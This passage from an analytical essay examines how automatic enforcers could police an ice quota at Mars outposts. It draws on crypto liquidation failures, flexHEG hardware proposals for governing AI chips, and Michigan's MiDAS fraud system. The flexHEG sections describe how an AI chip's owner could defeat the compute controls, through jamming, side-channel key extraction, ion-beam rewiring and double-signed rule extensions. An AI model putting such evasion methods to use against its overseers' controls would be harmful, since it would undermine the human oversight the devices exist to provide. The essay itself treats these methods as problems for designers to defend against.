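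A miner on Mars would lose this race almost every time, because Earth's miners would usually add another block or two before hearing about the Martian one. Puente and Puente estimate the chance that a block is wasted as 1 − exp(−*D*/*b*), where *b* is the time between blocks and *D* is the delay. They set *D* at 44 minutes, the longest round trip. At ten minutes per block, about 99% of blocks would be wasted. To keep the waste to 5%, the time between blocks would have to be about 14.7 hours. The estimate is rough, and using the one-way delay would halve that time, but even then asking a bank on Earth by radio would be faster.

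Puente and Puente leave Bitcoin on Earth unchanged and give Mars its own ledger, which a fixed group of operators could run. Each Martian token stands for one bitcoin locked up on Earth. Payments between parties on Mars are settled there, and a bond could be forfeited there too. An exchange of tokens for bitcoin on Earth settles only after messages have travelled between the planets.

Payments between the planets need deadlines that allow for the delay. In one example, Puente and Puente start with a usual safety margin of 144 blocks, then add 11 for a 44-minute round trip and an hour of waiting, and two for retries. The total of 157 blocks, about 26 hours, is enough on an ordinary day, but the deadline would need roughly 2,600 more blocks to outlast an 18-day conjunction.

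Their main invention is a chain of receipts. Each relay that passes a message along signs a receipt showing when the message arrived and left, and links it to the previous receipt. If the Luxembourg company had to send its meter logs to Earth by a certain date, the receipts could support its claim that the logs left on time. They can't prove that the logs are accurate or will arrive, since a relay can sign a receipt and then drop the message. If all the relays collude and the public clocks are also compromised, the receipts are no more reliable than the relay operators' word.

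This makes the bond vulnerable to late or forged news from the other planet. If thieves on Earth steal the bitcoin behind the Martian tokens, the tokens still look sound on Mars until the news arrives, which normally takes minutes but can take up to 18 days during a conjunction. A company whose bond consists of these tokens has nothing to lose by forfeiting it, and if the company hears of the theft first, it can also spend its other tokens on fuel before the sellers find out. A forged report of a theft would make the controller treat a sound bond as worthless and declare an honest company in default.

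Puente and Puente require important operations, such as withdrawals, to fail closed when the clocks can't be trusted. This is fairly harmless for a bond, because a company can usually wait a few weeks to get its deposit back. It is riskier for a company's working funds, because a rival could freeze them by jamming the link. The ice companies could avoid most of these problems by depositing fuel in a shared depot on Mars. The meters, the controller and the bond would then be in one place, and no report from Earth would affect them.

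### March 2020: forfeiture with a late price

Lending programs on blockchains already seize deposits without a human decision. A borrower deposits collateral, and if its price falls too close to the debt, the program lets others liquidate it, or sell it to repay the loan. The program gets the price from a data feed called an oracle. Most of these borrowers have not broken a promise, so their losses are weak evidence about deterrence, but they show how automatic seizure works under strain.

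MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, accepted the currency ether as collateral for loans in Dai, a token meant to be worth a dollar. On 12 March 2020, during the first panic over the coronavirus, ether lost more than 40% of its value. The fall triggered almost 4,000 auctions of collateral worth about $10.4 million in total, according to *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020).

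The network was so busy that transaction fees rose sharply. Consensys' *How the Ethereum Blockchain Network Performed During the Global Market Shocks* describes how MakerDAO's price feed got stuck in the queue. Some borrowers used the delay to rescue their deposits, while others lost everything as soon as the new price arrived. DeFi Saver, a service whose software repaid customers' loans before they reached the danger zone, saw that the next update would take the price from $166 to $136 in one step, skipping the range in which the software could act for many customers. Its staff repaid debts by hand and cut the number of accounts in danger from 80 to 30.

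The auctions failed too. High fees kept most bidders out, and the few who remained could win by bidding nothing. ForkLog counts 1,462 auctions won this way, and Consensys puts the ether these bidders took at more than $8 million. MakerDAO was left with about $4 million of bad debt, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). It covered the shortfall by selling new tokens, as *While Stability Lasts* (2020) recounts, but refused to compensate the borrowers.

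Sources disagree about why the network clogged. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) blames an attacker who flooded it with worthless transactions, while *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) attributes the congestion to the fall in price. The second explanation doesn't require an attacker and is easier to believe. But a similar attack would be possible on Mars, where a cheater might jam the link between a meter and the controller.

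MakerDAO lengthened its auctions to six hours. A later redesign, which *StableSims* (2022) models, takes each auction's opening price from the oracle. This makes it much harder to win with a bid of zero, but a wrong oracle price can now both trigger a seizure and distort the sale.

### October 2025: forfeiture with a local price

On 10 October 2025, a threat of 100% US tariffs on Chinese goods set off a far larger crypto crash. In about a day, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions traders had opened with borrowed money, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025).

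Many traders on Binance, the largest exchange, had deposited a token called USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar. Binance valued it at the price on its own market. When buyers there disappeared, that price fell to about 65 cents, while USDe stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Holders were still able to redeem more than $2 billion of it within 24 hours, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. But Binance's system marked the deposits down and liquidated accounts that would have been solvent at other exchanges' prices.

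The price of a second token, WBETH, should have raised even more suspicion. WBETH represents ether that its owner has lent to the Ethereum network, so it should trade close to the price of ether. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* reports that WBETH fell to $431 on Binance, although ether never went below $3,435. Comparing the two prices would have caught the error. Binance had announced a better way to value WBETH only days earlier.

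The faulty prices did not cause the whole crash. Binance says the market hit bottom at about 21:20 and USDe lost its peg only after 21:36. Binance has an interest in giving this account, but it fits the timing at Hyperliquid, a rival exchange, where forced closures peaked between 21:16 and 21:21. Galaxy, an investment firm, attributes $10.08 billion of that day's futures liquidations to Hyperliquid and $2.31 billion to Binance.

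Hyperliquid also closed $2.047 billion of profitable positions that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). An exchange may close positions on the winning side of a trade when the losing trader's deposit can't cover the loss. If a bond on Mars turned out too small, a similar rule would make neighbours who had kept the agreement pay for the shortfall.

The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported that Binance later repaid about $283 million. It paid affected customers the difference between their liquidation price and the market price at midnight. It then promised another $300 million to customers with forced liquidations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). A late review can correct a money penalty in this way if somebody solvent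 is willing to pay.

### Relying on one data source

MakerDAO used a late price, and Binance used a current price from one unusual market. The ice controller could fail in either way. If its only meter stopped reporting for a month and then sent the month's total, the Luxembourg company could go from 470 tonnes to 510 without getting the warning at 480. If the meter drifted, the controller would register a breach that nothing else at the site confirmed.

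Some lending programs avoid false alarms by assuming that a token is always worth a dollar, but this exposes lenders to loss when its price really falls. If the token drops to 50 cents and the program lends 80 cents against it, anyone can buy it, borrow the 80 cents and never repay. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports 15 events in three years in which programs kept valuing tokens above their market price. Losses totaled $686.8 million, 66% of which fell on lenders who had never held the token. After October 2025, Binance added a price floor for USDe to its index, which reduces false alarms but could hide a real collapse. A controller on Mars that always counted a Martian token as one bitcoin would have the same weakness.

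*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that price errors and failed liquidations both become more likely in a market crisis, when lenders most need the seizure to work. On Mars, a dust storm could similarly cut power to the meters just as both companies pump extra ice for emergency fuel. If *p* fell to 50% and *q* rose to 30% during the storm, the $12.8 million bond would deter only breaches worth up to $2.6 million. The companies should therefore estimate *p* and *q* for a bad month instead of an average one.

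The second meter proposed earlier would help, as would more time. Lending programs have to act quickly because their collateral may lose value by the minute, but fuel in a depot keeps its value. The controller could freeze the bond at once, so that the company can't withdraw it, and declare it forfeit only after 30 days, which is long enough to wait out a conjunction and consult people on Earth. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the wait reduces the penalty's present value by less than 1%.

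### Exclusion from shared services

Companies at Mars will probably share relay orbiters, navigation beacons and docking ports. Whoever runs these can refuse service to a customer within seconds, and the customer does not need to deposit anything.

Franchises on Earth work in a similar way. Williamson cites an example from the economist Benjamin Klein, in which a franchise owner must rent the land under their shop from the parent company on a short lease. If the owner lets quality slip, the parent can end the lease, and the owner loses whatever they can't move. An outpost that has built its antennas and docking ports to fit a shared network has made the same kind of investment, but exclusion hurts it only if no other network will accept it.

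Ferguson and Haqq-Misra used the histories of the international telecommunication and postal unions to work out how rival settlements on Mars might keep common standards. They doubt that ordinary sanctions would work there and expect enforcement to come "automatically through mutual vulnerability". In their examples, neighbours cut off a settlement that broadcasts on unauthorized frequencies, and a settlement with incompatible life-support connectors gets no emergency aid.

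Neither would happen to a company that broke the ice quota, since its radio would still work and its connectors would still fit. Somebody would have to decide to exclude it. Even in the radio case, neighbours can refuse to relay the settlement's messages, but its transmitter can still interfere with theirs.

Ferguson and Haqq-Misra also describe a case in which a member threatened to leave the network. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the postal union over rates that favoured foreign shippers, because it expected the others to give way rather than lose their largest member. A company that owns most of the landing pads on Mars could make the same threat. Exclusion works only against members that would lose more from it than the rest of the network would. The network's operator should also be independent of the companies in dispute. In 1865, the founders of the telegraph union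 rejected a plan to put its headquarters in Paris because they feared French influence, and later chose neutral Switzerland.

### Services that keep people alive

The most powerful threat would be to cut off air, water or rescue, but human enforcers would probably not carry it out. Friedman gives the example of King Stephen of England, who agreed to a truce while besieging a castle in the twelfth century and took the commander's young son as a hostage. The commander used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, the father replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

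Automation would make the threat credible, because a machine would carry it out automatically, but would also make it unacceptable. Most of the crew may have had no part in the breach, and the managers who ordered it may be safe on Earth. With the 2% error rate used above, the machine would also cut off one honest crew in 50, and no later payment could bring those people back. Article V of the Outer Space Treaty is a further legal obstacle, because it requires astronauts of one member state to give "all possible assistance" to those of another.

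A service is safe to withhold if nobody's life will depend on it while the exclusion lasts, even if something else breaks. It should also be easy to restore, and its loss should not endanger the neighbours.

| Service | Safe to withhold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distress channel and collision warnings | No | Their loss endangers the neighbours as well |
| Air, water, power or medical rescue | No | The crew could die |
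| Docking for a ship with people aboard | No | It may not have the fuel to go elsewhere |
| Docking for export cargo | Yes | The company loses income but no supplies |
| High-speed data relay | Yes, down to a basic rate | The basic rate still carries medical calls and life-support data |
| Precise navigation for mining robots | Usually | The robots can stop and wait |
| Spare parts from a shared workshop | Only some | A part for a drill may also fit a water pump |

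Loss of export docking is the penalty that best suits the ice quota. If the Luxembourg company turns its extra ice into rocket fuel for sale, refusing to dock its tankers removes the profit from the breach as well as punishing the company. If access to the dock is worth $2 million a month, a little over six months of exclusion costs the company as much as forfeiting the $12.8 million bond.

The operator would have to check the list regularly, because an outpost's needs change. A data link used for films this year may carry a surgeon's instructions next year. Needs can also shrink. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra warn that settlements may stop cooperating once they can support themselves, and an outpost with its own relay and landing pad would lose little if it were excluded.

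## Updating and restraining an enforcer from far away

As an outpost grows, the list of services that are safe to withhold will change, and the ice quota may have to change too. Somebody on Earth therefore needs to be able to update the machine's rules remotely, or the first ruleset will be permanent. That access has to be limited, because otherwise the company that the machine is supposed to restrain could use a transmitter to rewrite the rules itself.

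The most detailed published design for this problem comes from AI policy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which would surround an AI chip and enforce rules on what the chip may compute. The device is meant for treaties on Earth between states that distrust each other's AI programmes, but those states face a similar difficulty, because each wants to restrain a machine in a rival's building.

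### What is inside the box

A tamper-resistant enclosure holds the chip and its memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe walls with a fine conducting mesh inside. Breaking the mesh with a drill changes the mesh's electrical resistance, which a sensor can measure. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running if somebody cuts the power.

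A small computer inside the enclosure, called the guarantee processor, sits between the chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data going in and out, sign reports about that data, and block work that breaks the rules. Its design would be open source so every state could search it for hidden controls.

If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys so that nobody can then use it to sign convincing reports. It can also destroy the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses or discharging capacitors into it. The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

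The processor accepts a new ruleset only if enough approvers have signed it. The approvers would be states or groups of states, and the manufacturer stores their public keys in the device. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the new file, checks each signature against it, and counts each approver with a valid signature once.

For the ice agreement, the box would hold the controller and the meter. Unlike a chip's computation, the water flows outside the box, through a pipe that the crew can reroute. The controller should therefore be part of something the outpost can't easily replace, such as the electronics that drive the pump's motor.

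Earth can't rely on sending the device an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner decides which messages reach the device and can block that one. The only reliable remote off-switch is permission that expires unless Earth renews it. An owner who unplugs the antenna to block a stop order also blocks the next renewal.

### Who may change the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic procedure for updates and how states might abuse it. Suppose the ice agreement adopts this procedure, with the United States, Luxembourg and a neutral state such as Switzerland as approvers.

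All three have to sign a new ruleset, which prevents two of them from writing rules at the third's expense. But this gives each a veto, so the rules are never stricter than the least worried approver will accept. Voting would be faster, but if *k* of *n* votes are enough, a state can block a rule only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand that many. A compromise is to require fewer signatures for small changes. For example, two approvers might be enough to move the quota between 450 and 550 tonnes, while any other change would need all three.

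Each ruleset expires after a set period, such as three months, and the device locks if nobody has installed a newer one. Without a deadline, a company could ignore any update it disliked. It could also wait until its neighbour had installed the stricter rules and then be the only one still able to do what they forbid. The deadline also gets security fixes installed. Aarne and Petrie suggest periods as short as a month for the first versions, when errors are most likely, and longer ones later.

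Expiry makes the veto far more dangerous, because an approver who refuses to sign anything can shut down every pump and may demand an unrelated concession in return for a signature. The danger is greatest if the approver has secretly broken the lock on its own side's device, since a shutdown would then hurt only the other sides.

To prevent this, some fraction of the approvers can extend the life of the current ruleset. But if one signature is enough, Luxembourg could sign the lower quota along with everybody else and then secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset for its own company. The pump would keep running under the old quota, and its controller could not detect that a newer one existed.

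If an extension needs *m* of *n* signatures, it takes at least *m* signers to extend secretly and at least *n* − *m* + 1 to block an extension. These two minimums add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed *n*, making one abuse harder makes the other easier.

| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend in secret | Approvers needed to hold the rest hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, so impossible |
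| 2 | 2 | 2, so impossible | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With only two governments, one can always commit one of the abuses alone. This is why Switzerland is included, although two of the three could still collude.

Double signing also has technical remedies. Devices could report which version they are running, but an owner might hide some by claiming they were lost in transit. Approvers could instead keep their signing keys in sealed devices that number every signature, so that they could not sign two conflicting versions unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Version reports would work better on Mars. Two controllers a few kilometres apart could compare versions every hour, even while the Sun blocks signals from Earth, and neither company could plausibly claim to have lost its only pump.

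An expired device could revert to a restrictive fallback ruleset instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no approver can take away what it allows. For the ice pump, the fallback might allow one tonne a week, which gives a crew of 20 about 7 litres a day each and leaves little to sell as fuel. An approver who refuses to sign can then do much less harm. But a company might choose to stay on the fallback and ignore all later rules, so a generous fallback weakens the agreement. The fallback is also hard to fix, since nobody can force the owner to install a correction.

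The last option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to build one is with voluntary updates, because owners will install only those that give them more freedom. Each party then knows when it signs the strictest rules it will ever face. But the parties cannot tighten the rules in response to bad news, and a party that bargains for lax rules at the start keeps them for good. A ratchet suits the ban on unsterilized probes, which could begin as a ban on all launches to Europa and later admit approved designs. It does not suit the ice quota, which may need to be cut if the deposit turns out to be smaller than anyone thought.

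### A new quota on its way to Mars

Suppose a survey does find less ice, and the approvers cut each company's quota from 500 tonnes a year to 450. Engineers test the new file on a copy of the controller, and the third approver signs it at noon on a Monday. The file takes up to six and a half hours to reach the outpost, most of it waiting for an orbiter. The controller checks the signatures and checks that the version number is higher than the current one, so that nobody can reinstall old rules. The new quota is in force by Monday evening.

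If the approver signs just after Mars has gone behind the Sun, the file may wait about 18 days. If the new quota is 50 tonnes a year lower, the company pumps about 2.5 tonnes too much in that time, which hardly matters. A greater danger is that the old ruleset expires during the gap and the pump drops to its fallback. The approvers can prevent this by extending the ruleset the day before contact ends.

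Suppose the Luxembourg outpost dislikes the new quota and jams the incoming signal. If its last extension arrived that morning and lasts 90 days, the company can keep pumping at the old rate for 90 days and gain about 12 tonnes. After that, the fallback allows it one tonne a week instead of the 8.6 it would get under the new quota, so in less than two weeks it loses more than it gained. This deterrent depends on the ruleset having a weekly limit as well as an annual one, because otherwise a company with a big enough pump could take the whole year's 500 tonnes before the 90 days were up.

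The jamming might also block the American company's messages. Its controller can't distinguish a jammed link from a broken one, so its pump would drop to its fallback too, even though the company had done nothing wrong. But a signed message is valid whoever delivers it, so, as Petrie and Aarne note, a licence can reach the device by any channel. An American engineer could pick up the message at an antenna outside the jammer's range and drive it back on a memory card.

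### How long an authorization should last

A shorter authorization reduces how long an outdated rule can survive, but it makes a broken link more dangerous. If an authorization lasts *L* days, an outpost that cuts its link can keep an old rule for up to *L* days. If Earth sends a renewal every *r* days, an honest outpost is certain to outlast only breaks of up to *L* − *r* days, because a break may begin just before the next renewal arrives. The table assumes weekly renewals and the cut of 50 tonnes a year.

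| Authorization lasts | Extra ice for a company that cuts its link | Break an honest outpost is certain to outlast | Example of such a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.4 tonnes | 3 days | A minor relay fault |
| 30 days | 4 tonnes | 23 days | A conjunction |
| 90 days | 12 tonnes | 83 days | A long repair with parts at hand |
| 1 year | 50 tonnes | 358 days | The loss of a relay orbiter, if another can take over within a year |
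| 1,200 days | 164 tonnes | 1,193 days | Waiting for a new antenna from Earth |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a link. On Mars these would lapse at every conjunction unless Earth issued a longer one beforehand. Thirty days would normally be enough. Only a licence of more than three years would protect an outpost whose last antenna fails just after a launch window has closed, but a government should not want a rule that takes three years to change. It would be better to give the outpost a spare antenna and a fallback it can tolerate if the licence lapses. Between stars, a licence would have to last for years just to cover the signal's travel time.

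Renewing more often protects honest outposts without keeping old rules in force any longer. But officials who have to sign every week will probably automate the signing, and then a signature no longer shows that anyone has looked at the case.

In Petrie's design, the device generates a random number and the licence is valid only for that number, which prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Each renewal therefore needs a full round trip. The device also has no allowance each time it starts up. A power cut on Earth would therefore cause only a short wait, but one on Mars on the first day of a conjunction could leave the pump without authorization for 18 days. Petrie also describes a variant that replaces the random number with a permanent counter. Earth could predict the counter's next values and send spare licences in advance, but the company could then hold out for longer against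 a new rule.

Petrie's allowance runs down with each operation the chip performs instead of with each day. That would suit a pump well, because a licence for 40 tonnes caps what the company can take during any silence, however long, and an idle pump uses none of it. This method also doesn't rely on a clock, which an owner might try to slow down. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the design, puts the clock under tamper detection. With AI chips, Petrie and Aarne worry that an operator could secretly save up allowance, but this matters less for ice, because the meter still counts everything pumped towards the annual quota.

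### A mining robot and an air plant

Whether a device should fail closed or fail open depends on what happens when it stops and on what its owner gains by cutting the link.

| Device | If it fails closed | If it fails open | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining robot | The company mines about 25 tonnes less over 18 days and can catch up later | The company unplugs the antenna and digs as much as it likes | Closed, with heaters still on |
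| Air plant | The crew die when their reserves run out | The company can make more oxygen than agreed | Open |
| Lock on a probe's rocket | The launch may miss its window | An unsterilized probe may reach Europa | Closed |

A fail-open air plant may leave a loophole, because oxygen is also a large part of rocket propellant. A company that wanted to sell more propellant than the agreement allows could run the plant at full power and blame a broken link. Designers can close the loophole without affecting the crew's air by moving the controller from the plant to the machine that liquefies oxygen for rockets, which can safely fail closed.

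The designers also have to trace what each device supplies. If the air plant makes oxygen by splitting water, as it probably would at an outpost on an ice deposit, it needs about a litre of water a day for each person. A pump that stopped completely would cut off the air as well, once the tanks ran dry. The pump's fallback of 7 litres per person covers this, but only if the crew don't use most of it for washing.

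Self-destruction is an extreme form of failing closed. It makes sense for an AI chip that the owner can replace within weeks, but a new controller could take 38 months to reach Mars. False alarms would also be more likely there, because the enclosure's sensors react to temperature changes and radiation. Temperatures on Mars swing by tens of degrees between day and night, and more radiation reaches the ground than on Earth. If each controller had a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, an outpost with ten would have nearly a 10% chance of losing at least one each year. It would be safer for a pump controller that detects tampering to erase its keys, which alerts Earth, and keep running under the fallback ruleset.

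Sealed hardware also wears out, and nobody can repair it without breaking the seal. Petrie and Aarne recommend sealing in spare hardware so that the device keeps working after a few failures. They cite a 54-day run in which Meta trained an AI model on 16,000 chips and was interrupted 466 times, mostly by faulty hardware.

### A device in the hands of the party it restrains

The company will have the controller in its own building for years before any inspector from Earth can arrive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes attackers by their resources. A company trying to save money will mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded group can work out secret keys from a chip's power consumption, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks a signature. A state can open the chip and rewire it with an ion beam.

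Ansari argues that even a state can't do this to thousands of chips, so the protection doesn't need to be perfect. It only has to make cheating cost more than obeying, or make it leave traces that an inspector would find. The point about scale is much weaker on Mars, because a single controller may govern a company's entire quota, and an attacker would then have to succeed only once.

The crew would not need to be experts either. The company could buy copies of the controller on Earth, have specialists attack them until they found a reliable way to defeat it, and radio the instructions to Mars. The instructions would arrive long before inspectors could. The parties need an open design to trust the device, but an open design also makes copies easier to obtain.

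Petrie's design was meant to protect large numbers of chips, but it would also make a single chip harder to break. It scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit checks its own licence and controls logic that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging that logic. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of a large AI chip. A motor controller is far simpler, so its makers would need a bigger chip than the job requires, but the added cost would be small compared with the cost of a flight to Mars.

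Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's devices, because each wants the other's device to be hard to open. American engineers would build the box around the Luxembourg company's controller, and vice versa. They advise against having a rival build the guarantee processor, because the rival could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to shut down the other side's machines.

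To catch sabotage in the factory, they would have inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices carried the flaw, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but this method wouldn't work for a handful of controllers bound for Mars. The two companies could instead order ten controllers, pick two at random to fly, and dismantle the other eight. If one of the ten had been sabotaged, there would be an 80% chance that it was among those dismantled.

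Ansari favours devices that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. If the agreement allowed visits, the American crew on Mars could check the seal within a day. The controller could also send a signed "all OK" message every hour. Opening the box erases the signing key, which stops the messages. A broken link would stop them too, so silence should lead to a visit, not a penalty. This is enough for the ice quota, because even a late penalty deters cheating, but not for the lock on the probe's rocket, because the launch can follow soon after the break-in.

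Automatic rules also create a problem for the party that keeps them. If the Luxembourg company breaks its controller, the American pump is still limited to the quota. Aarne and Petrie consider this a weakness compared with agreements that rely only on verification, which let the victim respond as soon as it detects the cheating. The ice agreement could release the American pump from the quota when its neighbour's messages stop, but then the American company would gain by jamming them. A human judge at the outpost could inspect the controller and decide whether to release the pump.

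An attacker might find it easier to go after the signing keys on Earth. Stealing enough of them would let the attacker write new rules for Mars, and destroying every copy would leave the pumps on their fallback rules until new hardware arrived. Petrie recommends backups in several places and keys that work only when several parties cooperate. The controller should also support more than one signature method, including some resistant to quantum computers. If a future computer broke a controller's only method, a replacement controller would have to come by ship.

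### Prototypes and tamper resistance by late 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and placed FlexHEGs and embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave a lower rating, speculative, to a scheme in which several parties must sign before a large AI training run can start. That scheme has no agreed way to handle a signatory who doesn't respond. Building the devices might take 18 months to 4 years, and deploying enough of them could take another four. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne stated the original goal as deployment by 2027, which now looks unattainable.

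Some of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip through its power consumption. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Keyfort, a 2026 research system that adds a secure clock, secure updates and protection of stored data to a processor's isolated area. Expiring rulesets would need all three. Commercial AI chips already check signatures on their firmware, but according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), their makers do not claim to protect the chips against physical attack.

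The strongest enclosures on sale protect small cryptographic modules. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of the four, though attackers had broken an older IBM module. They still thought a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the standard's current version was not written with state attackers in mind.

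Enclosures for whole AI chips are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists them among proposed solutions, and a start-up called TamperSec is developing one. In a job notice for the company, jonathan h wrote that the enclosure prevents changes to a chip even at the nanometre scale, but a job notice is weak evidence.

Governments are still arguing about a much milder measure. The US Chip Security Act would require AI chips to have a way to verify their location, but not to enforce any rules. The bill is a response to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who cosponsored the bill says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately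 told him it could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026.

FlexHEG research is about data centres, which have steady power and cooling and are a plane ride away for inspectors. A cheap way to learn more about how an enforcer might hold up on Mars would be to install a sealed controller on a water pump at an Antarctic station, keep inspectors away for two winters, and offer the residents a large prize for getting extra water from the pump.

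## Wrongful enforcement when human review arrives late

A tamper-proof controller can still act against a company that has kept the agreement. If breaches are rare enough, even an accurate controller will make this mistake more often than it catches a real breach.

Suppose the controller checks the pumps 100,000 times, and 100 of those checks coincide with a real breach. If it correctly classifies 99% of breaches and 99% of non-breaches, it will detect 99 breaches but also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 checks. Of its 1,098 actions, 91% would be against an innocent party.

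More generally, if a share *b* of events are breaches, and the controller detects a share *s* of breaches and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of innocent events, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

*p* = *bs*/(*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With the figures above, *p* is 9%. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about the breach rate, which here is one in 1,000. More frequent checks also lead to more wrongful actions. Checking two pumps every hour means 17,520 checks a year, and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 175 wrongful actions.

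Adding a second sensor greatly reduces wrongful enforcement if its errors are independent of the first sensor's and the controller acts only when both report a breach. The controller will then act wrongly in one of every 10,000 checks on a compliant party.

| Arrangement | Breaches caught, out of 100 | Innocent checks acted on | Share of actions that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 999 | 91% |
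| Two independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms from a shared fault | 98 | 108 | 52% |
| Two sensors that always err together | 99 | 999 | 91% |

A small shared fault removes most of the improvement. Two meters from the same factory may drift in the same way, and a power surge may disrupt meters from different factories at once. A person who checks an alarm using the controller's data and rules does not provide an independent check either, as the Michigan case showed.

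### How Michigan's computer found fraud

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. The system cost $47 million, according to Gilman (2026) in *Code and Consequences*, and the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how the system worked:

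1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had said, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online or 14 on paper.
3. Fixed rules called logic trees turned silence, or certain answers, into a finding of intentional fraud.
4. MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
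5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted. If that was not enough, the agency took part of their wages.

The program could not determine whether a claimant had intended to deceive. A claimant who said a mistake was unintentional could still be found to have committed fraud. The agency's previous questionnaire had included a warning that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud, but the new one did not.

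Many of the discrepancies were also false. As Gilman explains, MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. So someone who worked six weeks, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the next seven seemed to have hidden seven weeks of wages. MiDAS also searched up to six years back, and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. An ice controller that treated a missing meter report as a breach would repeat this mistake.

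Patti Jo Cahoo, a plaintiff in the federal case, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS classified her case as fraud because she had not answered the questionnaire. She was billed $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency because she was no longer claiming benefits.

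### How often it was wrong

The agency eventually reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015, covering 49,910 people. Claimants had already appealed 4,955 of the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the rest.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
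|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases.

The more widely quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when officials had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 computer-decided cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all of the computer's unappealed decisions. A separate audit in February 2016 found that judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017), but people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

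Not all of these reversals mean that the claimant was owed the money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The agency had a reason to describe its own errors mildly, but the distinction between overpayment and fraud matters for an ice controller. A meter may correctly record that a company pumped 520 tonnes, but it can't show why. A controller should therefore impose only penalties that depend on facts its sensors can measure, and leave penalties for deliberate cheating to people.

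The investigators were wrong less often than the computer, though their cases may have been different. Nearly half of their findings were still wrong. The District Court notes that staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as MiDAS. If they did, anyone who followed the rules would repeat the computer's errors.

### How long correction took

Grant Bauserman's case shows how slowly a correct objection could take effect. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts that on 3 December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested within the deadline, but the agency seized his tax refund on 16 June 2015, before resolving the protest. On 30 September, 301 days after the first notice, it declared its findings void, and it returned the money.

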